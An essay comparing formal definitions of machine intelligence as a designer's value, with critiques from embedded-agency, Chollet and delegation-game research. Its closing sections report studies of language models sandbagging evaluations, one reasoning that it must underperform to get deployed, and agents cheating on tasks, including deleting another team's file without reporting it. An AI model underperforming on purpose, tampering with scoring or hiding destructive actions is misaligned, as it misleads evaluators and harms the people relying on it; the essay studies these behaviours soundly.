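The 2013 proposal left two further problems open. First, some utility functions are so easy to satisfy that a trivial program gets the maximum. For example, a designer who only wants a robot to stay still needs a program that does nothing, which few people would call intelligent. Second, verifying the score can take too much computation. Kosoy argued that it must be possible to measure intelligence with limited computation, because natural selection had limited resources and still produced intelligent animals. A score that averages over all computable worlds fails this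 requirement, because some of those worlds take an astronomical amount of computation to simulate.

Kosoy also tried to repair the evidential score in April 2013. She added to the model a generic process that tends to select intelligent programs, so that this process, rather than the unicorns, would explain why the machine contains a good program. The definition was circular, because the process selects programs by the score it helps to define, and she had no proof that a solution exists. The repaired score also still favoured two-boxing when the predictor forecast the selection process itself. Kosoy defended this at the time by arguing that the process selects for intelligence, not utility. That position is hard to defend if one measures intelligence by its value to a designer.

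### The first revision of 2014

*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* returned to the updateless approach and this time produced a number for every program:

I(P) = Σ w(H) × E(U | H produces P)

The sum runs over hypotheses H about the whole universe, including the machine, and w(H) is the weight of H. Unlike in the evidential score, the weights do not depend on P. The supposition that the program is P is used only within each hypothesis, as an assumption about what its calculations yield.

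To make sense of such assumptions, Kosoy assigned probabilities to mathematical statements using a method another researcher had proposed. The method labels each statement true or false by a fair coin toss, then discards every set of labels that contains a contradiction of length D or less. With only two statements, "this program returns 7" and "this program returns an odd number", there are four possible sets of labels. One calls the first statement true and the second false, which is a short contradiction. Discarding it leaves three, so the first statement has a probability of 1/3 and the second 2/3. As D grows, any statement with a proof eventually reaches a probability of 1. The score uses the largest D at which "H produces P" is not yet refuted, and this D serves the same purpose as the time limit T*.

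The weights changed as well. The model is now an "innate model" of the universe, which the designer expects to hold for about t steps, and the weight of a hypothesis, before rescaling, is

w(H) = 2^(−L(H)) × (1 − e^(−τ(H)/t))

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and τ(H) is the number of steps for which it agrees with the innate model. When t is 1,000, a hypothesis that agrees with the model for only one step keeps about a thousandth of its weight. It would have to be about ten bits shorter than a hypothesis that always agrees with the model to have the same weight.

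Some hypotheses are much more than ten bits shorter. One commenter proposed a universe that just counts 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and asked how an agent would ever show that this hypothesis was wrong. Kosoy replied that a large enough t suppresses such hypotheses. She conjectured, without proof, that there is a critical value of t below which an agent trusts its own mind too little to learn anything, and above which it can use what it knows to learn more.

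The commenter then attributed the problem to the rules that connect a description of the universe to an agent's inputs. If the innate model describes particles in classical terms, even an accurate hypothesis written in terms of quantum mechanics may fail to match it from the first step. Kosoy answered that a hypothesis must include its own translation into the model's terms, and that a complicated translation makes the hypothesis longer and so reduces its weight. This answer is consistent, but it means that a designer's way of describing the world affects which theories of physics get a high weight.

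Others worried about the probabilities of statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. One argued that these probabilities might keep changing forever as D increases, and another suggested a different procedure that is certain to converge. Kosoy thought the question made no difference if the utility function is computable, but she could not prove that the probabilities converge. She accepted a separate criticism, that a program reasoning in the same system of logic as her score runs into the obstacle that Fallenstein and Soares encountered with successors.

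The post also offers a way to avoid choosing a utility function in advance. The machine starts with a storage device that holds a formula for utility, and the model leaves open which formula it is. A program scores well if it can read the formula and achieve high utility by it, whatever the formula is. A program that only stands still would no longer get the top score. This restores a measure of general ability, but for a designer who does not yet know what the machine will be for.

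### Two universes in place of one

Kosoy was dissatisfied with the metric within weeks. Nobody knew how to choose t, and the innate model amounted to a partial update on evidence, which an updateless theory is supposed to avoid. Counterfactual mugging shows why updating can be a problem. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a program that pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a program that refuses is worth nothing. An agent that has seen heads and considers only what can still happen will refuse to pay.

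The February metric could handle this case if the agent exists whichever way the coin lands, but not if the agent exists only on heads, because the innate model assumes that the agent always exists.

A small error in the innate model could also do great damage. Suppose the model describes a human brain down to its subatomic particles, and the person discovers that the brain is a simulation accurate only to the level of molecules. The model was then wrong from the start, so the person has no reason left to trust any thought, including the discovery.

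Kosoy's revised metric of March 2014 separates the machine's rules from the real world. The program is chosen in an "ideal" universe, which contains a perfect copy of the machine that nothing can damage. Utility depends on a second, physical universe, whose probabilities are Solomonoff's original weights without any innate model. The two universes do not interact and are connected only by logic. If the ideal calculation yields P, certain things follow about calculations in the physical world. For example, a mail sorter's chip may overheat and misread its memory in the physical universe, so a good program is one whose damaged and imperfect copies still sort many letters.

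This version keeps the designer's decision more explicitly than the others do. Kosoy summed it up by defining an agent's intelligence as the updateless value of the decision to create it.

Removing the innate model made the utility function harder to define. The model had fixed the terms in which the designer could say what was good, and without it the function must assign a value to every possible universe. Kosoy's example was a designer who cares about gliders in the Game of Life. The designer would need a rule for interpreting any universe as a grid of cells, and a second rule for cells that disobey the laws of the game, perhaps giving them no value. The logical obstacle also remained. Kosoy later adapted a method for letting programs trust their successors, but said that it raised questions she did not fully understand.

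### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a different theory of agents that are part of the world. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and that the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set. The agent is this cautious because it is inside the universe and too small to contain a full description of it.

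Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. The agent locates itself in the same way, by working out where its own source code runs and on which inputs. Losses, which replace utilities, depend on which programs run and what they return.

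The theory evaluates a policy by supposing that the agent's code follows it, as updateless decision theory does, but the agent is responsible for its response to a history only if the universe really ran it through the earlier steps of that history. Kosoy and Appel considered it unfair to hold an agent responsible for copies that someone started with fake memories, because an agent that cannot trust its memory cannot learn. They called this part of the definition tentative.

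An agent's score, its "physicalist intelligence", is

g = −log Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the agent's own)

Someone has to choose the baseline distribution from which the random policy is drawn, as well as the prior and the loss function. If only one random policy in 1,024 could match an agent's policy, the agent would score 10, using base-2 logarithms.

A designer could supply all three ingredients, but the formula no longer evaluates the choice of program. It compares what the agent's code does with other things the same code might have done. It therefore leaves out how the world treats that code regardless of what it does, which designer's value includes. If a world gives program P the best possible result whatever P does, a designer should be eager to install P. But g is 0, because every policy for P does equally well there and a random policy is certain to match it.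 In a world that always punishes P, g is also 0, although the designer would get nothing from installing P.

The theory also places an odd restriction on what the designer can want. In Kosoy and Appel's formulation, running more programs can never make things worse, other things being equal. This makes death the worst possible outcome for an agent that cares only about its own experiences. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about. A designer who would rather have no factory than one that poisons its neighbours may be unable to express that preference. Kosoy and Appel listed several responses, including accepting this consequence, and Kosoy has since indicated that there seem to be ways to avoid it.

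## Does the score measure the program or the designer's knowledge?

Every version of designer's value takes its probabilities and utility function from someone other than the program. A designer who knows a lot about the world can get excellent results from a very simple program, which then scores high. Critics have aimed most of their objections at Orseau and Ring's equation because it leaves the most for the designer to supply.

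### A designer outside the world

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant object that the equation defines intelligence through "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside". To calculate a program's value exactly, the designer would have to consider every way the world might be and work out what would happen if the program ran in each one. Nobody inside the world can do that, since the world is larger than anything it contains. Defining intelligence in terms of a greater intelligence also seems circular.

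Demski and Garrabrant object that reasoning from outside is a different problem from reasoning from inside. They don't mind that nobody could run the calculation, because a theory can be useful without being practical. Their five-and-ten problem shows how the two kinds of reasoning differ. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. From outside, the problem is trivial, because you can try an agent that takes the $5, try another that takes the $10, and compare the results.

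Suppose the agent has to work this out for itself by reasoning about its own code. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would earn more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

If the statement had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent would not have taken the $10. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough takes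 the $5.

A designer avoids this problem by comparing agents instead of predicting a single one. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who can swap agents in and out has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a place for an agent, "which is most of the work".

That work is easy for the designer of the mail sorter, because the hole is an empty memory chip and the designer is separate from any program that might go into it. The designer also doesn't need to be superintelligent to make a useful estimate. The choice between programs A and B required three probabilities and six utilities. The objection is therefore much stronger against the equation as an account of how to think than as a way to score programs. It still applies to scoring in that a real designer's figures are estimates, and their quality depends on what the designer knows.

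### Where the probabilities come from

Soares makes a related objection about ρ, the equation's probabilities for what the world will do. These probabilities must already describe people's beliefs about the world, so he thinks the equation "sheds little light" on how a program inside the world should form its own beliefs.

Soares lists several questions that a theory of such learning would have to answer. One is which possible worlds to consider. Physics once looked Newtonian, so a list based on today's physics might leave out the real world. Another is what counts as success, such as whether a program should get credit for building itself a new sensor or for changing its surroundings to make them easier to predict. A third is how to weight the possible worlds by simplicity.

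Limiting the calculation to manageable worlds doesn't help. Suppose a program considers only worlds that take at most a million computing steps between one observation and the next. Simulating them all takes more than a million steps. The program's own world has to run the program, so it also takes more than a million steps, and the program has given it a probability of zero.

The utility function raises a similar difficulty. In Soares's example, the goal is to create as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. To apply this goal to a theory of the world, someone has to identify which parts of the theory are carbon atoms. A theory written in terms of quantum fields may contain nothing that matches them exactly. The equation leaves this translation to the designer too.

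Orseau and Ring concede much of this, saying that they greatly lack insight into ρ, which they describe as the universe we live in. In their defence, an expected value requires probabilities, and even Legg and Hutter's measure needs somebody to choose a reference machine. Soares is right that the equation doesn't explain learning, but a score can take somebody's beliefs as given, provided that whoever reports it says whose they are.

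The more practical danger is that the designer's beliefs are wrong. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains what happens when none of a reasoner's hypotheses is exactly true. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the reasoner's predictions will still never do more than ten bits worse in total than that hypothesis would have done. But the reasoner's estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, and designer's value is an average. A designer with good short-term forecasts could therefore still put a badly wrong value on a program.

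Later research has made some progress on beliefs for agents inside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that start with Solomonoff's weights over whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and predict their own actions along with everything else. To keep the predictions consistent, the theory uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. A program could ask the device what the program will do next and then do the opposite, so the device answers randomly where any definite answer would be wrong.

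Wyeth and Hutter call an earlier version of AIXI built on this device an excellent approach, partly because a computer could approximate it more and more closely. They say its main limitation is that it has no bound on its computing power. A designer could use such weights for ρ, but the weights would still favour whatever is simple on some chosen machine.

### Does the equation assume too little?

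Wyeth and Hutter have a different complaint about Orseau and Ring's equation. They think it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

The equation gives no kind of program a higher value than another until somebody supplies ρ and a utility function. For example, any string of bits within the length limit, even a meaningless one, has the highest possible value if utility is defined as 1 at every step when the world started with that string and 0 when it didn't.

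Orseau had answered a similar worry in an interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). Some people felt that the equation lost the essence of agency, which is to receive inputs and produce outputs. He replied that the usual framework also counts a stone as an agent, one that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output. He added that an advanced AI might copy itself across many computers and machines, which would make it hard to identify as a single agent. If the result is hard to work with, he said, the real world is to blame and not the framework.

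He did accept that the usual framework is fairly safe for an agent whose brain never breaks or ages and is immune to drugs, heat and other outside influences. Such an agent can even predict that a falling anvil will destroy its body, as long as the body is treated as part of the environment.

Orseau's reply is convincing about realism, but less so about usefulness. Legg and Hutter's measure allows stones and gives them low scores because it already specifies the rewards and weights. Under Orseau and Ring's equation, a stone gets a top score if the designer wants something that stays put. The equation is therefore best understood as a way to set out a problem. The mail sorter's result, for example, depended on the daily risk of heat damage that the designer assumed.

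### Programs that choose programs

Orseau and Ring avoid the problem of self-reference by letting the designer value each program from outside and pick the best. This works well for a person who compares finished programs.

This approach works less well when the designer is itself a program. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an AI that chooses its own next version either cannot justify a harmless rewrite of itself or trusts its successors so much that it puts off pressing a button forever.

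The excessive trust comes from a rule that if a successor using the same logical system proves a statement, the statement is true. Applied to "0 = 1", the rule implies that if the system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, it follows that the system never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that the AI's safe default is the worst possible policy. Any rewrite would then pass the test.

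Without the rule, the AI cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. The limit that blocks harmless rewrites also blocks endless delay, and a good solution would have to allow those rewrites without allowing the delay. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that the difficulty is limited to formal proofs, because a system that used probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same delay.

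A human designer can still give a low score to a program that never presses the button. But if the designer wants to prove that a self-rewriting program is safe, the easiest way is to reason in a stronger logical system than the program's. This again raises Demski and Garrabrant's worry that the designer must be more capable than the thing designed.

Human designers can also affect what they are trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no accurate map is possible. The same could happen to scores. Suppose program P is worth 0.8 and Q is worth 0.7, but a competitor reads the designer's published scores and blocks whichever program ranks first, making it worthless. The other program is then better, so a public ranking could not be right. The designer can avoid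 this by keeping the scores secret.

### A program that only contains the answer

Even if the designer had the right probabilities and could calculate every value correctly, a high score might not be a sign of intelligence, as two invented examples show.

Suppose a machine must open a lock with a million possible combinations and has time to try 100,000 of them. Utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. One program enters a single combination that the designer typed in, and another tries combinations in random order. If the designer knows the right combination, the first program is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.1. Yet the first program cannot open a lock with a different combination, and all the knowledge it uses came from the designer.

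Soares makes the same point about prediction. If a test consisted of one known environment, the highest-scoring programs would have that environment written into them, and the test would hardly measure learning.

The value of the stored answer depends on the designer's knowledge. If the designer thinks the remembered combination has a probability c of being right, the stored answer is worth c, and the search ranks above it when c is below 0.1. A designer with no idea of the combination could only store a guess, which would be worth one millionth.

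### A game that favours rigid programs

The second example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Here, the drivers are programs that can read each other's code before the game starts. A rigid program never swerves. A flexible program reads its opponent's code and swerves if the opponent is rigid. When two flexible programs meet, both swerve.

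| Program | Against a rigid opponent | Against a flexible opponent | Value if a share f of opponents is rigid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | −10 | 1 | 1 − 11f |
| Flexible | −1 | 0 | −f |

The rigid program is worth more than the flexible one when f, the share of opponents that are rigid, is below 0.1. If 5% of opponents are rigid, the rigid program is worth 0.45 and the flexible program −0.05. If 20% are rigid, the rigid program is worth −1.2 and the flexible program −0.2.

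The rigid program needs only one instruction, while the flexible one has to understand other programs. Yet when most opponents are flexible, a designer should install the rigid program, because opponents can see that it won't swerve, so they swerve instead. Understanding is a disadvantage when others can predict that it will make the program give in. If every designer keeps choosing whichever program is worth more, f moves towards 0.1. Both programs are then worth −0.1, so everyone does worse than if all the programs had been flexible.

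The outcome for two flexible programs is an assumption, because each would have to predict the other. MIRI notes that if each tries this by running the other's code, neither finishes. With a reflective oracle, they could settle on probabilities, and each would drive straight one time in ten. Their average result would be −0.1 instead of 0, which raises the threshold for f only slightly, to about 0.11.

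*Embedded Agency* gives a less violent example. An interviewer at a security firm can read applicants' source code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if stealing looked safe. A program that would steal whenever it could get away with it might be better at spotting opportunities, but the interviewer wouldn't hire it.

A sufficiently intelligent program might recognize the advantage of rigidity and rewrite itself before the game. It would then get the same score as the one-line program, so the score would not show which of the two had done any thinking.

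### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet argues that good results at a task don't necessarily show intelligence, because skill depends on what a system knew at the start and how much practice it had, as well as on how well it learns. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system almost any level of skill.

Chollet's example of gaining skill through data is a table that pairs situations with the right responses. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one in the table. This is barely learning, but with unlimited data it could master any video game. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

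Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His formula is, in words,

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill required × expected (difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

The expectation is over the courses of training that would bring the system up to the required skill. The other three quantities use Kolmogorov complexity, and each compares something with the shortest program that has the required skill:

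- **Priors** are the share of that program's information that the system contains before training.
- **Experience** is the amount of new and relevant information that the system receives during training, as a proportion of the same total.
- **Difficulty** is the share of the program that one would still have to work out, given the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

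Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The other learns more slowly and needs experience of 0.9, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The program with the stored combination has priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so its ratio is 0, although it gets a perfect score on designer's value.

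The two measures differ because Chollet's formula scores the system that generated a program, while designer's value scores the installed program.

Chollet calls his definition useful but doesn't claim it is the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

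### Making the designer less certain

The lock example suggests a way to answer Chollet's objection without giving up designer's value. If a program's score comes from the designer's knowledge, one could recalculate it for a designer who knows less. A stored answer would lose value faster than a good learner would. Program B, the fixed routine, is worth 0.8 to a designer who is certain of the most complex environment, but 0.33 to one who thinks all three environments are equally likely. Program A, the learner, is worth 0.4 to the first designer and 0.70 to the second.

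Uncertainty can also make learning valuable in the game of chicken. Suppose the designer thinks the share of rigid opponents is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The rigid program is then worth −0.375 and the flexible one −0.125. A third program would be worth 0.125 if it learned the true share and then became whichever type was better before any opponent read its code. If the designer had already known the share, the third program would have had no advantage over the better of the other two.

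But uncertainty does not always favour the more flexible of two fixed programs. Their values depend only on the average of f, so if the designer thinks f could be anything from 0 to 0.15, the rigid program still has the higher value.

Chollet himself notes that preparing a program for the unexpected can make it longer. In his example, a program learns to label points on a line from two examples, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, but it is longer. A designer who was sure of the short rule would see the extra length as waste.

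Making the scorer less certain helps only if the uncertainty covers things the developer didn't know either. If the scorer doesn't know the combination of the lock but knows that the developer did, the stored answer is still worth 1. Chollet calls the ability to deal with things the developer didn't know "developer-aware generalization", and he criticises tests made up of many tasks for letting developers see the tasks in advance.

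The value also doesn't reflect how much data a program learned from, and no change in the probabilities can fix this. Two programs that behave identically after installation, and have the same physical effects, have the same value to every designer, even if one learned its behaviour from a hundred examples and the other from a billion. Chollet's formula would give very different scores to the systems that produced the two programs.

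The designer can include this difference in the score by treating the untrained learner as the program to install, which makes training part of the history that utility measures. Suppose each training example lowers utility by 0.001 and two learners both reach a performance of 0.9. A learner that needs 100 examples is worth 0.8, and one that needs 500 is worth 0.4. Efficiency now affects the score, but only to the extent that using data and time lowers the designer's utility.

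There is also no obvious place to stop making the designer less certain. Spreading the probabilities over every computable environment leads back to Legg and Hutter's measure, which depends on a reference machine. Hibbard showed that, for one class of environments, equal weights give every agent the same score. Chollet would limit the tasks to those that matter to humans and allow for the knowledge that humans are born with. He considers it unsound to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, because a measure always needs a range of tasks, and the value of one range over another is subjective. Varying the designer's uncertainty answers part of Chollet's objection because it exposes programs that depend on a designer's foresight, but somebody still has to decide what the designer is uncertain about.

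### Scores from different designers

Two designers cannot compare the sizes of their scores, even if they have the same probabilities. A utility function represents how one designer ranks outcomes and risks. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision.

In the original example, the designer valued A at 0.445 and B at 0.73. If the worst outcome counted as −1 instead of 0, and the best still counted as 1, the values would be −0.11 and 0.46. B is still the better program, but it is about 1.6 times as good as A only on the first scale. Comparisons between differences stay the same on both scales, so B is still about 79% of the way from A to the combined program, which was worth 0.805 on the first scale.

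Orseau and Ring require utilities to lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't give different designers a common unit. Suppose the first designer learns of a possible outcome ten times as good as the best one considered so far, though neither program could ever bring it about. To keep the maximum at 1, the designer has to divide all the other utilities by ten, so B's value falls from 0.73 to 0.073 even though B hasn't changed. Similarly, if a second designer values a chess program at 0.9, that is no reason to think the chess program is more intelligent or useful than B.

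Several kinds of score avoid this problem, but each measures something else. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian score depends only on how rarely a random policy does at least as well as the program, so changing the units of utility doesn't affect it. But a mail sorter and a chess program could both score 10 even if their tasks differ in importance and in difficulty for a good learner. Another possible score is the amount each designer would pay for a program, but a rich designer may pay more for a smaller benefit.

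The remaining option is to apply one utility function and one set of probabilities to every program. Chollet's formula does something similar by assigning each task a value, which he says is subjective, so that skills at different tasks can be added up. The resulting scores are comparable, but they measure a program's value to one standard designer, whose needs may differ from a particular buyer's.

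## Can a low score mean a capable program that does not do what its designer wants?

Suppose the designer who was choosing between the general learner A and the fixed routine B now has a third option, program C. In the most complex environment, which the designer considers 90% likely, C achieves a utility of 0.95 when it does its assigned task. But it does the task in only 60% of runs, and in the rest it does something worth nothing to the designer. C is worth 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 in that environment, compared with 0.8 for B. Even if C achieved full utility in both simpler environments, its overall value would be 0.613, less than B's 0.73.

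C is more able than B in the environment that matters most, so its low score there doesn't come from a lack of skill. Designer's value combines how well a program can do the task with how often it does it. In any one environment,

Value = q × a + (1 − q) × z

- q is the share of runs in which the program does the assigned task.
- a is the average utility of those runs.
- z is the average utility of the other runs.

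For C, q is 0.6, a is 0.95 and z is 0. Making C perfect at the task would raise its value by only 0.03, to 0.60. Making it do the task in 90% of runs would raise its value to 0.855, and C's value exceeds B's once q is above about 0.84. A program D that did the task in every run but achieved a utility of only 0.57 would have the same value as C, but its designer would need to improve its skill instead.

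Some designers also have to consider runs that do harm. If each of C's other runs had a utility of −0.5, C's value would be 0.37. Extra ability could then lower a program's value by letting the program do more damage in those runs.

None of this requires the program to share its designer's goal, as the example of the forgetful bird showed.

### Goals and competence in delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines alignment and capability separately. In a delegation game, each person (the "principal") leaves all decisions to one machine (the "agent"), and the agents interact. Every principal and agent has a utility function over the possible outcomes.

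**Individual alignment** measures how similar an agent's utility function is to its principal's. Since the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, Sourbut and colleagues first subtract a constant from each function and divide the result by its overall size. Then

Alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the two adjusted functions)

Alignment is 1 only if the designer and the agent have identical preferences, and 0 only if their preferences are exactly opposite. Suppose a designer values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 2, and the agent values them at 0, 2 and 1. Their alignment is 0.5 in the version that Sourbut and colleagues used for their experiments, which subtracts the average and measures straight-line distance. An agent that valued the outcomes at 10, 20 and 30 would have an alignment of 1.

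**Individual capability** is how far an agent gets from its worst option towards its best, by its own utility function and given what the other agents do. If its worst option is worth 2 to the agent, its best is worth 6, and it obtains 5, its capability is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. The principal's opinion of the result does not affect this score. In the example with three outcomes, a perfectly capable agent would choose the second outcome, which gives the designer 1 instead of 2.

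Agents can also fail their principals by failing to cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues describe two self-driving cars that can each take the autobahn or a beach road. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but congestion costs each car 3 if both take the autobahn and 2 if both take the beach road. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the beach road, the average would have been 4. If the passengers' preferences matched their cars' exactly, both cars would be perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, but the passengers would still do worse on average than they could have.

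Two other measures cover such cases. Collective alignment compares each agent's preferences with the welfare of the whole group. Collective capability measures how far the agents improve on the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent. Whatever values three of them have, the fourth can take any value from 0 to 1 in some game. High capability therefore gives no information about alignment, and neither capability nor alignment gives information about cooperation.

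They also prove an upper limit on how much welfare the principals can lose compared with the best possible outcome. With one designer and one program, the terms for cooperation drop out, leaving

Designer's loss ≤ 4K × S × (1 − alignment) + r × R × (1 − capability)

S is the overall size of the designer's utility function after subtracting the constant, and K depends on the distance measure. R is the difference in the program's own utility between its best and worst outcomes, and r converts the program's units into the designer's. If alignment and capability are both 1, the designer loses nothing.

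The limit is much less informative when either measure is low. In the example with three outcomes, K is 1 and S is about 1.41, so the formula limits the designer's loss to about 2.83. But the designer could never lose more than 2, and actually loses 1.

With several principals, perfect individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability still don't guarantee the highest total welfare, because the agents may weight the principals' interests differently than the principals' own utilities would. These conditions guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

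In experiments with randomly generated games of about ten outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues set three of the measures to 0.9 and varied the fourth. Average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games.

These definitions are hard to apply to program C because its results fit two descriptions. C might be pursuing the task in every run and failing in 40% of them. Or it might be pursuing a different goal in those runs and achieving it every time, in which case its capability is close to 1 and its alignment is lower. Sourbut and colleagues found alignment easier to estimate than capability, because measuring capability means comparing what an agent did with alternatives it may never choose. But their data included the agents' own payoffs. Nobody can observe the payoffs of a language model, if it has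 any, so its alignment is likely to be much harder to estimate than in their experiments.

### What does it mean for a language model to try?

A definition of capability that doesn't need the program's utility function would avoid this problem. Adapting philosophical accounts of human abilities, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They call language models non-agents for convenience, but take no position on whether models are agents.

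On this account, C is more capable than B in the most complex environment, because C achieves 0.95 when it does the task. Harding and Sharadin distinguish being able to hit a home run from being able to hit one on the next pitch, and their account is about the first, more general kind of ability. A designer who installs C gets the results of particular runs, including the 40% in which C does something else.

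The account also requires deciding what belongs to the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes text broken into tokens and gives every possible next token a score. They treat everything around that function, such as standing instructions and content filters, as background conditions. But they suggest that a feature that stays the same in every evaluation can count as part of the model.

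Whether a chatbot lacks an ability or merely fails to use it depends on what the people using it can change. Suppose a chatbot has a filter that blocks all questions about chemistry. A developer who can remove the filter has a model that can answer them, but for a company that rents the chatbot and can't change the filter, the result is the same as if the model knew no chemistry.

The word "tried" still needs a definition. The simplest suggestion is that a model tries to do a task when somebody instructs it to, but C receives the same instruction in every run, and models often refuse tasks they could do. Another suggestion is to read the model's written reasoning to see what it intends. A third is to look for the best performance an evaluator can elicit from the model, although too much training could teach it a new ability.

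Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm objected to conditional accounts of human ability on the grounds that a person may be unable to try. Someone with a severe phobia could pick up a spider if they tried, but they can't bring themselves to try, so it seems wrong to say that they can do it. Similarly, a model might refuse a task whatever the prompt. It would be useless for that task to a company that can only prompt it, but someone who obtained its parameters and trained away the refusal might get excellent results. The possibility of removing the refusal matters more to those who assess dangerous abilities.

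### Models that do badly on purpose

The clearest cases of a model not trying come from research on sandbagging, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as deliberately suppressing a demonstrated capability in an evaluation. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models not trained to deceive can underperform when given cues about the consequences of being evaluated. In programming tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to fail and then produced correct code, so a model's stated intention is an unreliable sign of whether it is trying.

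*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes another case. Researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics and that nobody would deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It did worse than when it was told only the goal, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

The drop shows that the lower score underestimated the model's ability. It is weaker evidence that the model was disobeying anyone, because the model had been given the goal of advancing mathematics, and holding back served that goal by helping it get deployed. The same behaviour was a failure for an evaluator who wanted an accurate score. Whether a model is aligned therefore depends on whose goals are being considered, as designer's value does.

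Sandbagging is harder to detect in a model that hasn't already shown what it can do, because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, underperformance is relative to a capability that may be unknown. In the paper's tests, an answer counts as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second language model, after reading the whole transcript, classifies the error as deliberate. This avoids counting honest mistakes, but it could miss a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal that it is sandbagging.

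*Below-Chance Blindness* borrows a different method from neuropsychologists, who use it to catch patients faking memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers to 20 four-option questions will get about five right by guessing, and has only a 0.3% chance of getting none right. A score of zero therefore suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. A score near chance therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

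### How often do AI agents cheat?

An agent can also appear to succeed without doing what its designer wants. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tests 20 models on 25 scenarios and scores each model by the average share of runs in which it cheated.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, with each model attempting every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A run like that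 leaves the teams worse off than no run at all, so z would be negative.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Four models whose parameters anyone can download had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. The figures are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

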